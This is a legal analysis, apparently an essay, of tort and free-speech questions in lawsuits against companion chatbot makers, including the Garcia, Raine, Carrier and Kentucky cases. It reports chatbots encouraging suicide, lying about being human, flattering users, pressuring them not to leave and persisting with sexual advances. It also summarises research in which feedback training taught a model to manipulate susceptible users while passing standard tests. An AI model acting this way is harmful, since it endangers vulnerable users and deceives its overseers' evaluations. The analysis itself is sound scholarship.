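Garcia alleges that he became addicted within a couple of months. He quit his basketball team and spent more time alone in his room. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took his phone away. Five days later he found the phone and asked the Daenerys character what it would think if he came home right now. The character replied "please do", and he died by suicide soon afterwards.

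Garcia also complained about how the company had built the characters. They stuttered, wrote "Uhm", showed moving dots as if someone were typing, and often insisted that they were real people.

### Why the IIED claim failed

Judge Conway wrote that Florida law typically requires offensive physical contact for conduct to count as outrageous, and all of Sewell's interactions took place through his phone or other devices. She took this rule from her own 2014 decision in a suit against TracFone Wireless. She also cited a federal appeals court ruling that obscene comments and invitations to have sex do not meet Florida's standard.

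That is thin support for such an important point. "Typically" leaves room for exceptions, and the judge did not discuss Sewell's age, his dependence on the app or the ten months of conversation, all of which would matter under the Restatement. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Eric Goldman criticised most of the order but called this dismissal a tiny victory for the defence. He still wanted to know why the conduct was not outrageous, because the answer might have affected the other claims.

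The judge added that Garcia's IIED claim would have failed even if the conduct had been outrageous, because the characters sent their messages to her son Sewell rather than to her, and she was not there when he read them. The judge relied on *M.M. v. M.P.S.* (1989), in which a Florida appeal court rejected an IIED claim by parents who learned only later that someone had sexually abused their daughter.

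Garcia had sued on behalf of Sewell's estate as well as for herself, so Goldman asked why the judge distinguished between mother and son. The judge did not explain. One likely reason is that Florida's wrongful death statute generally ends a dead person's own claim for the injury that killed them and gives the family a wrongful death claim instead.

### Why the negligence claims survived

The defendants argued that they had no special relationship with Sewell and so owed him no duty. Florida law does not usually make anyone liable for another person's suicide unless they had taken custody and control of that person, as a hospital does with an inpatient. Garcia conceded that nobody at the company had physical control over her son, but argued that its control over the chatbot was enough. The judge found that she had cited no authority for this.

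The judge found a duty on other grounds. In *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992), the Florida Supreme Court held that a duty arises whenever someone's activity creates a general and foreseeable risk of harming others. The defendant must also be in a position to control the risk. Judge Conway held that the defendants had created such a risk by releasing Character.AI to the public and that they could control it.

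Almost any product creates some foreseeable risk, so this test could cover many companies. Garcia involved unusually specific allegations about what these defendants knew. In 2021 Google had refused to release an earlier chatbot that the two founders had worked on there, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had also warned that people might read too much meaning into a language model's text.

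Garcia would still have had to prove carelessness and causation. Because her case concerned a death, the judge had no reason to discuss Florida's impact rule. A Florida user who suffered only emotional harm could make the same argument about duty and still lose under that rule.

### Defects in the app and ideas in the conversation

The defendants also argued that Character.AI was a service, not a product, so strict product liability did not apply. Courts generally refuse to treat ideas, words and images as products. In *Wilson v. Midway Games* (2002), a mother alleged that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son. The court rejected her product liability claim because the harm came from the game's expressive content.

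Software can still be a product in other respects. A Florida trial court allowed a product liability claim by someone hit by a Lyft driver whom the Lyft app had allegedly distracted. The claim concerned how the app worked, not any idea it expressed. Judge Conway adopted this distinction and held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app.

| Garcia's complaint | How the judge classified it | Could the company fix it without changing what the characters write? |
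|---|---|---|
| The app did not confirm users' ages | Design | Yes |
| It had no adequate way to report problems | Design | Yes |
| Users could not exclude indecent content | Design | Only partly, since the setting would change some replies |
| The characters had human mannerisms | Design | Partly for the typing dots, but not for "Uhm" |
| Some conversations were sexual | Content | No |
| Characters made remarks about suicide | Content | No |

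The last column, which is not part of the ruling, suggests that the distinction is weakest for the stutter. The stutter consists entirely of text, and a novelist who gave a character the same stutter would be making an artistic choice. The distinction is clearer for an age check, which has nothing to do with what a character writes.

The judge reasoned that even if the conversations had harmed Sewell, they were possible only because of the alleged design defects. Taken literally, this reasoning would let claimants turn almost any complaint about content into one about design, because some feature of an app always makes the conversation possible. A later court would probably want more direct proof that the missing feature would have prevented the harm.

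Goldman thinks the distinction is nonsensical. He argues that designing an app is a form of expression, and that nobody can describe a defect in an app without discussing what the app communicates. He also argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, prevents the government from requiring age checks online, so an app cannot be defective for lacking one. The US Supreme Court weakened that argument in June 2025, when it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites.

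His other objections are especially strong for chatbots. Game writers script most of their characters' lines, so a court can point to the script as the content. A chatbot's developer trains it to respond in certain ways, and the content comes from that training. If a model flatters people because of how its developer trained it, the flattery is both a design decision and content.

A workable compromise would treat a general tendency that the developer can measure and change as design, and the views expressed in a particular conversation as content. Garcia could then complain that the characters routinely discouraged users from leaving, but not that one of them had expressed a romantic view of death. Courts have not settled on this test, and developers would object that it still regulates what their chatbots write.

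### The other rulings in the order

Garcia won nearly every other point, usually because she had alleged enough to justify looking at the evidence.

| Issue | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to warn | Claim proceeds | Garcia alleged that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the dangers |
| Negligence based on breach of a Florida law about simulated sexual activity online | Claim proceeds | Neither side had properly argued whether the chats fell within the law |
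| Deceptive trade practices | Claim proceeds | Characters allegedly claimed to be real, and Sewell allegedly believed them |
| Unjust enrichment | Claim proceeds | The company allegedly gained subscription fees and valuable personal data |
| Google's liability as the maker of a component | Claim proceeds | Google allegedly contributed technology and helped build it into the app |
| Google's liability for aiding and abetting | Claim proceeds | Google allegedly knew of the defect and gave substantial help |
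| The founders' objection to being sued in Florida | Rejected for the time being | Garcia could gather evidence first, and the founders could object again after 90 days |
| Some defendants' complaint that the claims were too muddled to answer | Rejected | Each defendant had adequate notice of the claims |

The rulings on Google matter to companies that supply models to other developers. Goldman worries that any company that lets others build on its model could become strictly liable for whatever they build, and so might stop sharing its models. The order does not go quite that far. The judge relied on allegations that Google had helped integrate its technology into the app and had tailored its cloud services to Character.AI's needs. She distinguished those cloud services from services offered to everyone on the same terms.

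### Changing the facts

The two reasons for dismissing the IIED claim would apply differently to other claimants. Only the first row below is a holding, and the others are inferences from the order and the general rules on IIED.

| Facts | Florida's contact rule | Conduct directed at the claimant, or claimant present | Likely result for IIED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sewell dies and his mother sues in Florida | Not satisfied | Not satisfied | Dismissed |
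| Sewell survives and sues in Florida | Not satisfied | Satisfied | Probably dismissed |
| His mother is beside him, reading the messages, and sues in Florida | Not satisfied | Probably satisfied | Probably dismissed |
| His absent mother sues in a state without the contact rule | Does not apply | Not satisfied | Probably dismissed |
| Sewell survives and sues in a state without the contact rule | Does not apply | Satisfied | Could reach a jury if he can show recklessness |

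Probably no single change would have saved the claim. A surviving user in Florida would have received the messages himself, but there would still be no physical contact. If he had injured himself, he could bring an ordinary negligence claim and rely on the judge's reasoning about duty.

A mother who watched the messages would have a stronger IIED claim but could have a weaker claim for failure to warn. In Florida, a claimant who already knew a product's risks generally cannot show that a missing warning caused the injury. Garcia could say that she would have intervened if she had known what the app was doing, but a parent who had read the messages for weeks could not easily say that.

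A current case resembles the last row. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), an account by the claimant's lawyers, describes a suit filed on November 4, 2026. This is apparently the suit brought by the North Carolina couple. They allege that Google's Gemini chatbot diagnosed a 13-year-old girl with severe psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress. By March 2026 she was allegedly exchanging thousands of messages a month with it.

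Emma survived, and her claims include infliction of emotional distress. She also relies on California's companion chatbot law. If California law governs her distress claim, neither of the reasons that defeated Garcia's IIED claim should defeat hers. She would still need evidence of recklessness for IIED. She alleges that Google executives knew the model was their most dangerous yet but rushed its release to catch up with competitors.

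### Punishing speech because it is outrageous

The First Amendment can bar an IIED claim that satisfies state law. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the US Supreme Court overturned an award to the preacher Jerry Falwell over a crude magazine parody of him. It held that public figures cannot recover for the distress a publication causes them unless it contains a false statement of fact made knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. The justices worried that jurors would call speech outrageous because they disliked its message.

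In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to a private person's claim. Members of a church had picketed near a marine's funeral with signs claiming that God was punishing America. A jury awarded the marine's father damages for IIED, but a federal appeals court set the award aside. The Supreme Court upheld the appeals court's decision because the protest dealt mainly with matters of public concern and took place on public land.

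These cases are of only limited help to companion chatbot developers. Sewell was not a public figure, and a character that asks a boy to stay faithful is not contributing to public debate. A developer would have a better argument if the conversation concerned religion, politics or the ethics of assisted dying. The court's worry about subjective juries still applies, though, and much the same worry led Justice Hecht to call for abolishing the tort in Texas.

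The two decisions also do not directly answer a negligence claim, in which jurors do not decide whether speech was outrageous. Character Technologies therefore relied on a wider group of cases about books, films and games. Calvert (2025) writes in *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?* that extensive precedent supports the company's contention that courts dismiss negligence and product claims over harmful speech, even when a child has died by suicide.

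### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

The defendants argued that Garcia's claims would violate users' right to receive the characters' words. Judge Conway agreed that Character Technologies could assert this right for its users. She compared the company to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a sales restriction on behalf of young male customers.

But the judge was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The company had pointed out that the First Amendment protects video games and social media sites, and she wanted it to explain what the characters had in common with them. Games are protected because they communicate ideas through dialogue, plot and characters. She doubted that a language model's output was expressive in the same way.

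Judge Conway relied on a separate opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media moderation. Barrett suggested that a platform makes an expressive choice when it writes an algorithm to remove posts supporting a particular position. She was less sure that anyone makes such a choice when a platform uses an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leaves the tool to determine which posts are hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the AI tool's decisions.

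Goldman found this part of the order plainly wrong, because speech consists of stringing words together. He thought the judge could reasonably have asked who was speaking. The defendants avoided that question by relying on users' right to listen instead of their own right to publish. This might help them deny being publishers in a defamation case, but Goldman thought they gave up some of their best arguments. He also criticised the judge for relying on a non-binding opinion and for ignoring an Illinois ruling that rejected similar claims over the game platform Roblox.

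The free speech group FIRE took much the same view. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* describes its brief, in which the group argued that people use AI to create expression as they use any other tool. The group also urged the judge to allow an immediate appeal because a wrong ruling could otherwise stand for years.

In *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, the law professor Jane Bambauer gave the most persuasive example against the order, asking whether Florida could ban ChatGPT from producing criticism of the state's governor. Florida obviously could not, but it is hard to explain why if the output is not speech.

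Claimants have replied that the First Amendment does not protect defective products. MLex's *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue* (2026) reports that plaintiffs in a suit over a Gemini user's suicide argued that Google cannot escape liability for a dangerous product just because the product mimics human language. Garcia's lawyers welcomed the order on similar grounds in the Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*.

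Scholars who think the output is speech disagree about whose speech it is. The legal scholar Peter Salib, who denies that it is speech, summarises several of their positions. Cass Sunstein attributes the output to users, while Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson attribute it in many common cases to the system's creators. Lawrence Lessig thinks existing doctrine would probably protect AI output if courts applied it without thinking, which he sees as a reason to change the doctrine.

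The disagreement helps claimants a little, because companion characters often have no author in the ordinary sense. Nobody at Character Technologies wrote the final message to Sewell, and he would not have thought of it as his own speech. But readers often value writing without knowing who wrote it, and Bambauer's example would be just as troubling if nobody could identify the speaker behind ChatGPT's output.

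According to AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability*, the First Amendment covers AI output, but the law can still punish defamation, incitement, true threats and obscenity. For other content, protection depends largely on a rule's purpose and its effect on speech. This approach is a better starting point than Judge Conway's. A claim over missing age checks would burden speech much less than a claim that a chatbot should never discuss death.

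Claimants would still face a serious problem, because most harmful companion conversations do not fall into any of the categories of unprotected speech. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* predicts that the First Amendment would defeat most tort claims over chatbot speech unless the speech met the demanding test for incitement. This gives claimants good reason to focus on design, and developers good reason to argue that the claims are really about words.

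### How free speech affects the duty of care

Free speech concerns also influence whether courts recognise a duty. Bambauer observes in *Negligent AI Speech* (2023) that people give each other bad advice and wrong information all the time, and that courts have mostly not held them liable for it. AI changes the situation because a few wealthy companies now supply much of the advice, which makes them attractive to sue.

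In the *Garcia* duty ruling, Judge Conway relied on *McCain*, which concerned a man injured by an underground power cable. If the same test applied to conversation, a careless friend or a self-help author could owe a duty to everyone who might foreseeably react badly to their words. A court that wants to hold chatbot developers liable should therefore give a reason that does not apply to ordinary speakers, such as the developer's ability to test its product on thousands of conversations and correct it.

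In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley examined defamation, speech that forms part of a crime, and wrongful death. They found many obstacles to holding anyone liable for a model's output but opposed general immunity. They were equally wary of broad liability, and wanted the law to encourage specific technical measures that make models safer and more trustworthy. Their position is compatible with treating the output as speech, as Henderson and Lemley did elsewhere.

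The main danger of broad liability is that developers will make their chatbots refuse to discuss anything difficult. The Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI?* mentions a tracker of nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers and predicts that such cases could restrict users more than legislation does. A lonely person who wants to talk about grief would lose something if every companion just gave them a hotline number. Courts can reduce that risk by asking whether the developer took reasonable precautions rather than whether a conversation touched on a dangerous subject.

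### Section 230 and generated text

Developers may also rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the federal law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Under it, a site is not liable as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider". If a user defames someone on a forum, for example, the victim can sue the user but generally not the forum.

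A chatbot's reply is harder to attribute to someone else. Henderson and colleagues think that the answer depends on how the system works:

- A system that only quotes existing web pages resembles a search engine and is likely to receive protection, unless it distorts what it quotes.
- A system that retrieves web pages and paraphrases them is a harder case, because it can add claims that none of the pages contained.
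- A model that composes new text from patterns in its training data is unlikely to receive protection for that text.

Companion chatbots mostly belong in the last group. A developer's position is worse if it hires people to write or refine responses for training, because the output then looks more like the company's own speech. Ratings from ordinary users are more likely to count as information from someone else. Henderson and colleagues point out that this discourages developers from training on carefully written examples, which is safer than relying on whatever the public prefers.

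When a user writes a character, Character.AI could plausibly claim Section 230 protection for the name and description the user typed in and shared. It would have a much weaker claim for the character's replies, because Garcia alleged that even custom characters depended mainly on the company's programming and training data. Judge Conway did not rule on Section 230.

Several commentators who disagree about free speech agree that Section 230 does not protect AI output. The law professor Ryan Calo told the Daily Journal in August 2025 that the statute does not apply to ChatGPT because OpenAI itself publishes the output. Volokh and Bambauer both think the First Amendment protects AI output, but in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) they discussed why Section 230 does not. Some commentators disagree, including the lawyer Jess Miers, who argues that the output derives from text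 other people wrote.

Courts have said little so far about how Section 230 applies to AI output. On July 24, 2026, a Delaware court refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The court left novel questions open, so the ruling is weak evidence of how other judges would treat Section 230.

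Social media companies have a stronger Section 230 defence than chatbot developers because their users write the posts, but they have still struggled to rely on it. A California judge sent three cases over young users' mental health to trial despite Section 230 (Atkins, 2025, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*). After a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and Google, Meta asked the judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that other people's content, not the platform itself, had addicted the young woman who sued (Law360, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). A companion developer could not easily make that argument, because its own model produces the content.

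In August 2026 the federal appeals court for California and other western states held that Meta could not immediately appeal a ruling that denied it Section 230 protection. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, criticised the decision because companies will have to fight long and expensive lawsuits before they can appeal. Even a developer with a good Section 230 defence may have to wait, so losing the first motion in those federal courts now increases the pressure to settle.

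### How much weight the order carries

Judge Conway's order does not bind any other judge, even in her own court, and Florida's state courts can reject her reading of Florida law. She assumed that the allegations were true, and in several rulings, including the one on speech, she left the question open until she could see more evidence. Because the case settled, she never returned to those questions and no appeals court reviewed her rulings.

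Later cases have not replaced the Garcia ruling. *Does AI have speech rights?*, published by Columbia Journalism Review in mid-2026, found no definitive guidance from the courts. In April 2026, a federal judge let a ChatGPT wrongful death suit continue, but the decision dealt with the suit's overlap with a state case, not free speech. The coordinated California cases were still at an early stage in July, and lawyers expected the number of suits to double to at least 50, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). As of December 5, 2026, no appeals court appears to have decided whether a companion chatbot's output is speech.

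Other judges can still adopt the order's reasoning where they find it convincing, but some parts are better supported than others. The duty ruling relies on a decision of Florida's highest court, though that decision was not about speech. The Restatement and Florida appeal decisions support the requirement that a parent be present. The contact rule is less secure, particularly for a child whom a chatbot has manipulated for months. The speech ruling is the least secure because it depends on one justice's unanswered questions about a different kind of AI. A developer should not assume that the next judge will reject the defence, and a claimant should plead design defects that would survive if the judge accepts it.

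## Design and training choices that create exposure

A claimant who wants to avoid a free speech defence must identify a decision the developer made before the harmful conversation began. Such decisions also matter for intentional infliction of emotional distress, because the company's staff don't write the chatbot's messages but do decide which responses training rewards, what the software remembers and who can open an account.

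### How rewarding approval produces flattery

Suppose a user complains that his sister is jealous of him. The chatbot can agree, or it can ask what his sister might say. If raters, or users tapping a thumbs-up button, choose the agreeable reply even slightly more often, preference training can make the chatbot agree habitually. Each round of training pushes it towards agreement, and the developer then collects ratings on the more agreeable version and trains again.

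If people prefer the agreeable reply 55% of the time, the reward model scores it only about 0.2 higher than the other reply, since ln(0.55/0.45) is about 0.2. But a chatbot that only maximised its score would agree every time. Developers usually limit this effect by penalising the model for moving too far from its earlier version. The amount of flattery therefore depends partly on how strong engineers make that penalty.

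A developer can also train a chatbot to maximise the time users spend with it. A reply that solves the user's problem then scores badly because the user leaves, while one that ends with a question or an offer to stay scores well. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of XiaoIce, a companion with millions of users that its developers explicitly optimised for engagement. ChatGPT often invites people to keep talking, and the families suing OpenAI infer that the company optimised it for engagement too. That is plausible, but training on approval ratings alone could produce the same behaviour.

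Training chatbots on approval is common in the industry, so a court is unlikely to find it outrageous by itself. It matters more to a negligence claim, where the court would consider what a reasonable company would have checked before release. To argue recklessness, a plaintiff would need evidence that staff saw the harm and kept the reward unchanged.

### How training can single out susceptible users

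Thumbs-up buttons create a more specific danger because the person rating the reply is also the person it affects. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. They repeatedly trained it on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and some gave better ratings if it encouraged them.

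When every user rewarded encouragement, the chatbot began to support drug use, violence and theft within a few rounds of training. The researchers then made only 2% of the users susceptible, mostly by describing them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage those users while giving the rest appropriate advice.

An invented example shows why this can happen even when the large majority of users are ordinary. Each percentage is the share of replies that a group approves of.

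| Chatbot's behaviour | Ordinary users (98%) | Susceptible users (2%) | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone honest advice | 70% | 40% | 69.4% |
| Encourages everyone's harmful plans | 20% | 90% | 21.4% |
| Encourages only susceptible users | 70% | 90% | 70.4% |

The selective chatbot's average approval is one percentage point higher, so a manager who looked only at that average would see a tiny improvement. As long as the model can tell the groups apart, treating one badly does not lower its approval from the other.

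Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the problem either. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original model. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but not reliably. In a travel booking task, for example, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of booking instead.

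The experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but not that any current companion behaves this way. Williams and colleagues simulated all the users and wrote the prompts that made some of them easy to exploit. They got similar results with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, but those also date from 2024. Using paid raters should carry less of this risk, because the model usually has no information about them and cannot tailor its replies to their weaknesses.

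Manipulation aimed at susceptible users would meet the outrageousness requirement more easily than flattery of all users, because courts treat the abuse of a known susceptibility as an aggravating factor. A claimant would still face the difficulty that training, not an employee, had singled out those users. But the danger has been publicly known since 2024, so a developer that now trains on users' ratings and never checks how its chatbot treats the most dependent users looks at least careless.

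### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within a week because of "overly agreeable responses", according to *Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation*, a complaint filed in San Francisco in 2026. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal limiting sycophancy.

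The two families whose complaints describe GPT-4o's design in most detail cannot simply blame that update. Adam Raine died on April 11, before its release. Alice Carrier died in July, more than two months after OpenAI withdrew it, though her mother alleges that the model was still too agreeable.

The withdrawal is more useful as evidence of notice, because from that point OpenAI knew that its training could make ChatGPT flatter people and that its checks before release could miss the problem. The rule against using later safety improvements to prove fault would not help the company much in the Carrier case, because the withdrawal came before Alice's death. OpenAI can reply that it did not disregard the risk, since it removed the bad update within days.

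### What Kristie Carrier alleges about memory

Alice Carrier was a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal who had been diagnosed with borderline personality disorder in high school. According to her mother Kristie's complaint, she began using ChatGPT for technical questions in November 2023 and was soon asking it about loneliness and relationships. When she mentioned suicidal thoughts in March 2024, ChatGPT advised her to contact someone she trusted, call a helpline and consider therapy. In the complaint, Kristie describes that advice as appropriate.

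According to the complaint, ChatGPT's replies had changed by the summer of 2025. When Alice objected to its suggestion of a crisis line, it dropped the idea and agreed that calling one could "feel downright dangerous". It criticised her partner and often ended replies by inviting Alice to stay and talk. The complaint also acknowledges that ChatGPT gave her a crisis number the evening before she died.

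The contrast between 2024 and 2025 is the strongest part of this complaint, because the same person raised the same subject with two versions of the product. But by 2025 Alice was also in a worse state, had rejected the standard advice and was having much longer conversations, so the contrast doesn't prove that the updates caused the change.

OpenAI allegedly turned ChatGPT's memory on by default, and the memory stored details of Alice's relationships, medical history and suicidal thoughts. A note that a user fears abandonment can lead to a kinder answer, but it can also make criticism of her partner more persuasive. Such a note also gives the model the kind of cue that the chatbot in the Williams experiment used to single out susceptible users.

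The complaint's main example of this is weak. In May 2025 ChatGPT asked Alice whether she wanted to feel wanted for now or to be loved and safe in the long term. Her mother alleges that the question exploited Alice's insecurities, but a sensible friend might have asked the same thing. A claimant would do better to compare ChatGPT's replies with and without the stored notes.

### Weak crisis responses in long conversations

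A chatbot that responds well to one alarming message can still fail when a user sends many over a month. If it handles 99% of such messages properly and each reply is independent, the chance of at least one bad reply in 100 is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The risk may be higher in real conversations because the model continues the pattern of the text so far, so weeks of sympathetic agreement make more agreement likely.

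*Raine v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the complaint by Adam's parents, cites test results that support the same conclusion. GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm instructions when testers sent single prompts, but 73.5% in a later test that used conversations with several turns. Harder questions in the later test may account for some of the gap. The lower score suggests that a more realistic test was possible, but OpenAI published it four months after Adam died, so it doesn't prove what the company knew at the time.

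The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of the messages in Adam's chats for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to over 20 a week by April 2025, yet the system never ended a conversation. Automated flags do not prove that an employee knew about Adam, but the family can challenge how the system was designed to respond to repeated flags without proving that anyone read his messages.

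A photograph that Adam sent hours before his death allegedly scored 0% for self-harm risk, despite months of warnings in the same account. OpenAI could use the score to argue that it had no notice of the immediate danger, but the family could argue that a system that judged each image without considering the account's history was badly designed.

The parents point out that ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted books and could have ended conversations about suicide in the same way. Those refusals are good evidence that OpenAI could have built such a feature, but not that it would have been safe. Cutting off a suicidal person might leave them alone at the worst moment. A better design would have the chatbot stop discussing suicide methods, keep the person talking and bring in human help.

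OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rulebook for ChatGPT, may be the most direct evidence of a human choice, because people at OpenAI wrote and approved its rules. The Raines allege that it required the chatbot to refuse self-harm requests but also to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users to clarify what they meant. A conflict between these rules looks more like poor drafting than indifference, so it supports negligence better than recklessness unless someone had pointed the conflict out.

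Neither family pleads IIED or NIED. Both sue for wrongful death, product liability, negligence and unfair competition.

### OpenAI's answer to the Raine family

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its November 2025 answer, the company said he had told the chatbot that he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he began using it. It also said that in his last weeks he had described asking people for help and being ignored, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that the company was also blaming Adam for breaking its terms of use.

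Adam's history supports a serious argument against causation, since he might have died even without ChatGPT. But a defendant can be liable for making an existing condition worse, and the history also shows that Adam had told the chatbot how vulnerable he was. The argument about terms of use is weaker, because OpenAI could easily foresee that teenagers would discuss suicide with ChatGPT regardless of the terms.

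The company also says in its defense that ChatGPT directed Adam to help more than 100 times. According to the complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, so if both counts are right, it made roughly one referral for every dozen mentions. Those referrals were a real effort, but a referral does less good if the chatbot then continues the conversation as before.

OpenAI says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context. It gave the court the transcripts under seal. This is a fair objection to any complaint built on excerpts, and equally to a defence that counts only the referrals.

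### Characters that claim to be human or a therapist

Kentucky sued Character.AI's developer and its two founders in January 2026. The state is enforcing consumer protection law, so the limits on emotional distress claims don't apply, but its allegations describe several design choices that a private claimant could cite in such a claim.

A language model claims to be human partly because people wrote most of its training text, and people say they are human. Giving the model a persona strengthens this tendency, as does training it on ratings from people who prefer characters to stay in role. The Kentucky Attorney General's complaint in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026) quotes the company's help page as saying, "Characters are good at pretending to be real". It alleges that the app displayed a notice that characters were not real while the characters said they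 were.

A chatbot playing a fictional character needs some freedom to stay in role. A user who asks a detective character whether he has solved the case wants an answer within the story. Lying to a user who sincerely wants to know whether a person is there is dangerous. The lie could support an outrageousness argument if the user is a child or is losing touch with reality, and it also weakens any defence based on the notice. A developer could train characters to step out of role for sincere questions, but this would spoil some stories when the model misjudges the question.

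Kentucky also alleges that characters calling themselves psychologists, therapists and doctors gave minors mental health advice. Because the model was trained on a great deal of text about therapy, a user can create a convincing therapist just by labeling a character as one. The label bears mainly on whether the developer undertook to provide care. Blocking professional titles is easy, but it would also block harmless uses, such as a psychiatrist character in a murder mystery.

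Some of the state's newest allegations concern cruelty. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that passages unredacted in October describe a chatbot that called a user worried about their weight "a whale" and told them to starve themselves. In March 2025, a user allegedly emailed the company's help centre to report a chatbot that had mocked their mental illness and encouraged suicide.

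That email may support a recklessness claim more strongly than the insults do, depending on who read it and what they did next. The circumstances of the conversations remain unclear, and Oberoi could not reproduce the behaviour on the current app, which has since added crisis tools.

### Romantic role-play with children and missing age checks

The Kentucky complaint describes Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old who died by suicide in 2023. Several Character.AI characters allegedly had sexual conversations with her, and one told her how much it loved her. The state, citing a television investigation, says she mentioned her suicidal intentions 55 times and the app did not notify her parents.

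When the user is a young child, the main dispute in most states would be over the developer's state of mind. Knox and colleagues cite reporting that Meta's internal rules for its chatbots expressly allowed "romantic or sensual" interactions with children. Such a rule would be far stronger evidence than a bad conversation, because it would show that employees had considered the behaviour and permitted it.

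Until late 2025, Character.AI allegedly accepted whatever birth date a user typed in. Kentucky says the company also tracked how many users fell into each age group, including declared minors and children under 13. The company might argue that it did not know a particular user was a child, and those figures would not identify any one child. But they would make it hard to claim that nobody expected children to receive romantic messages.

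The company stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025 and began checking ages. Kentucky alleges that children can still get access by entering a false birth date. Stronger checks, such as identity documents or face scans, would exclude more children but also require adults to give sensitive information to a company that already stores their private conversations.

### A companion that ignores a refusal

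Adults can consent to a romantic companion, but some Replika users said they had wanted a friend and got sexual advances. *AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi, 2025) draws on 154,315 reviews of the app posted to the US Google Play Store between 2017 and 2023. After removing very short and very long reviews, the researchers kept 35,105 with negative sentiment. A language model picked out 1,040 that seemed to describe sexual harassment, and people who checked them confirmed 800.

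In 177 of those reviews, users complained that the behaviour persisted. Another 106 mentioned unwanted requests for photos or unwanted photos from the chatbot, and 85 described failed safety measures, such as the chatbot ignoring a command to stop or the user's chosen relationship setting.

We cannot tell from these numbers how common the problem was. People with complaints are more likely to write reviews, nobody verified the accounts, and the researchers did not check the reviews that the language model had rejected. The data also ends in October 2023, so it is weak evidence about Replika today.

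The complaints about persistence matter most legally. One unwanted advance from software is probably an annoyance, but a companion that keeps making advances for weeks after a clear refusal begins to resemble the repeated abuse in *GTE Southwest v. Bruce*. The reviews were also on a public page that any app developer can be expected to read. A claimant would still need more than an angry review to prove severe distress.

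It is safer to record a user's refusal as a setting that the model cannot override and that a filter enforces. The developer loses some flexibility, because a user who changes her mind must change the setting herself.

### Messages that discourage people from leaving

Many people say goodbye to a companion before closing the app, which gives the developer a chance to keep them there. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six apps respond. (The lead author, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, is not the Character.AI co-founder Daniel De Freitas.) In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a goodbye and classified the app's reply.

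Five of the six apps used manipulative tactics in an average of 37.4% of replies. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, never used them. A claimant could use this to show that a companion can work without manipulation.

The researchers then ran an experiment with 1,161 adults, who chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and said goodbye. Each person received a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones taken from the real apps, and could then leave or stay. In a separate study, 1,137 other adults read one of the same manipulative replies, or a slightly different neutral one, and rated from 0 to 100 how much the company deserved to be sued.

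| Reply to the goodbye | Messages the user then sent | Extra seconds spent | Deserves to be sued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 17 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 17 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 37 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 20 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 16 |
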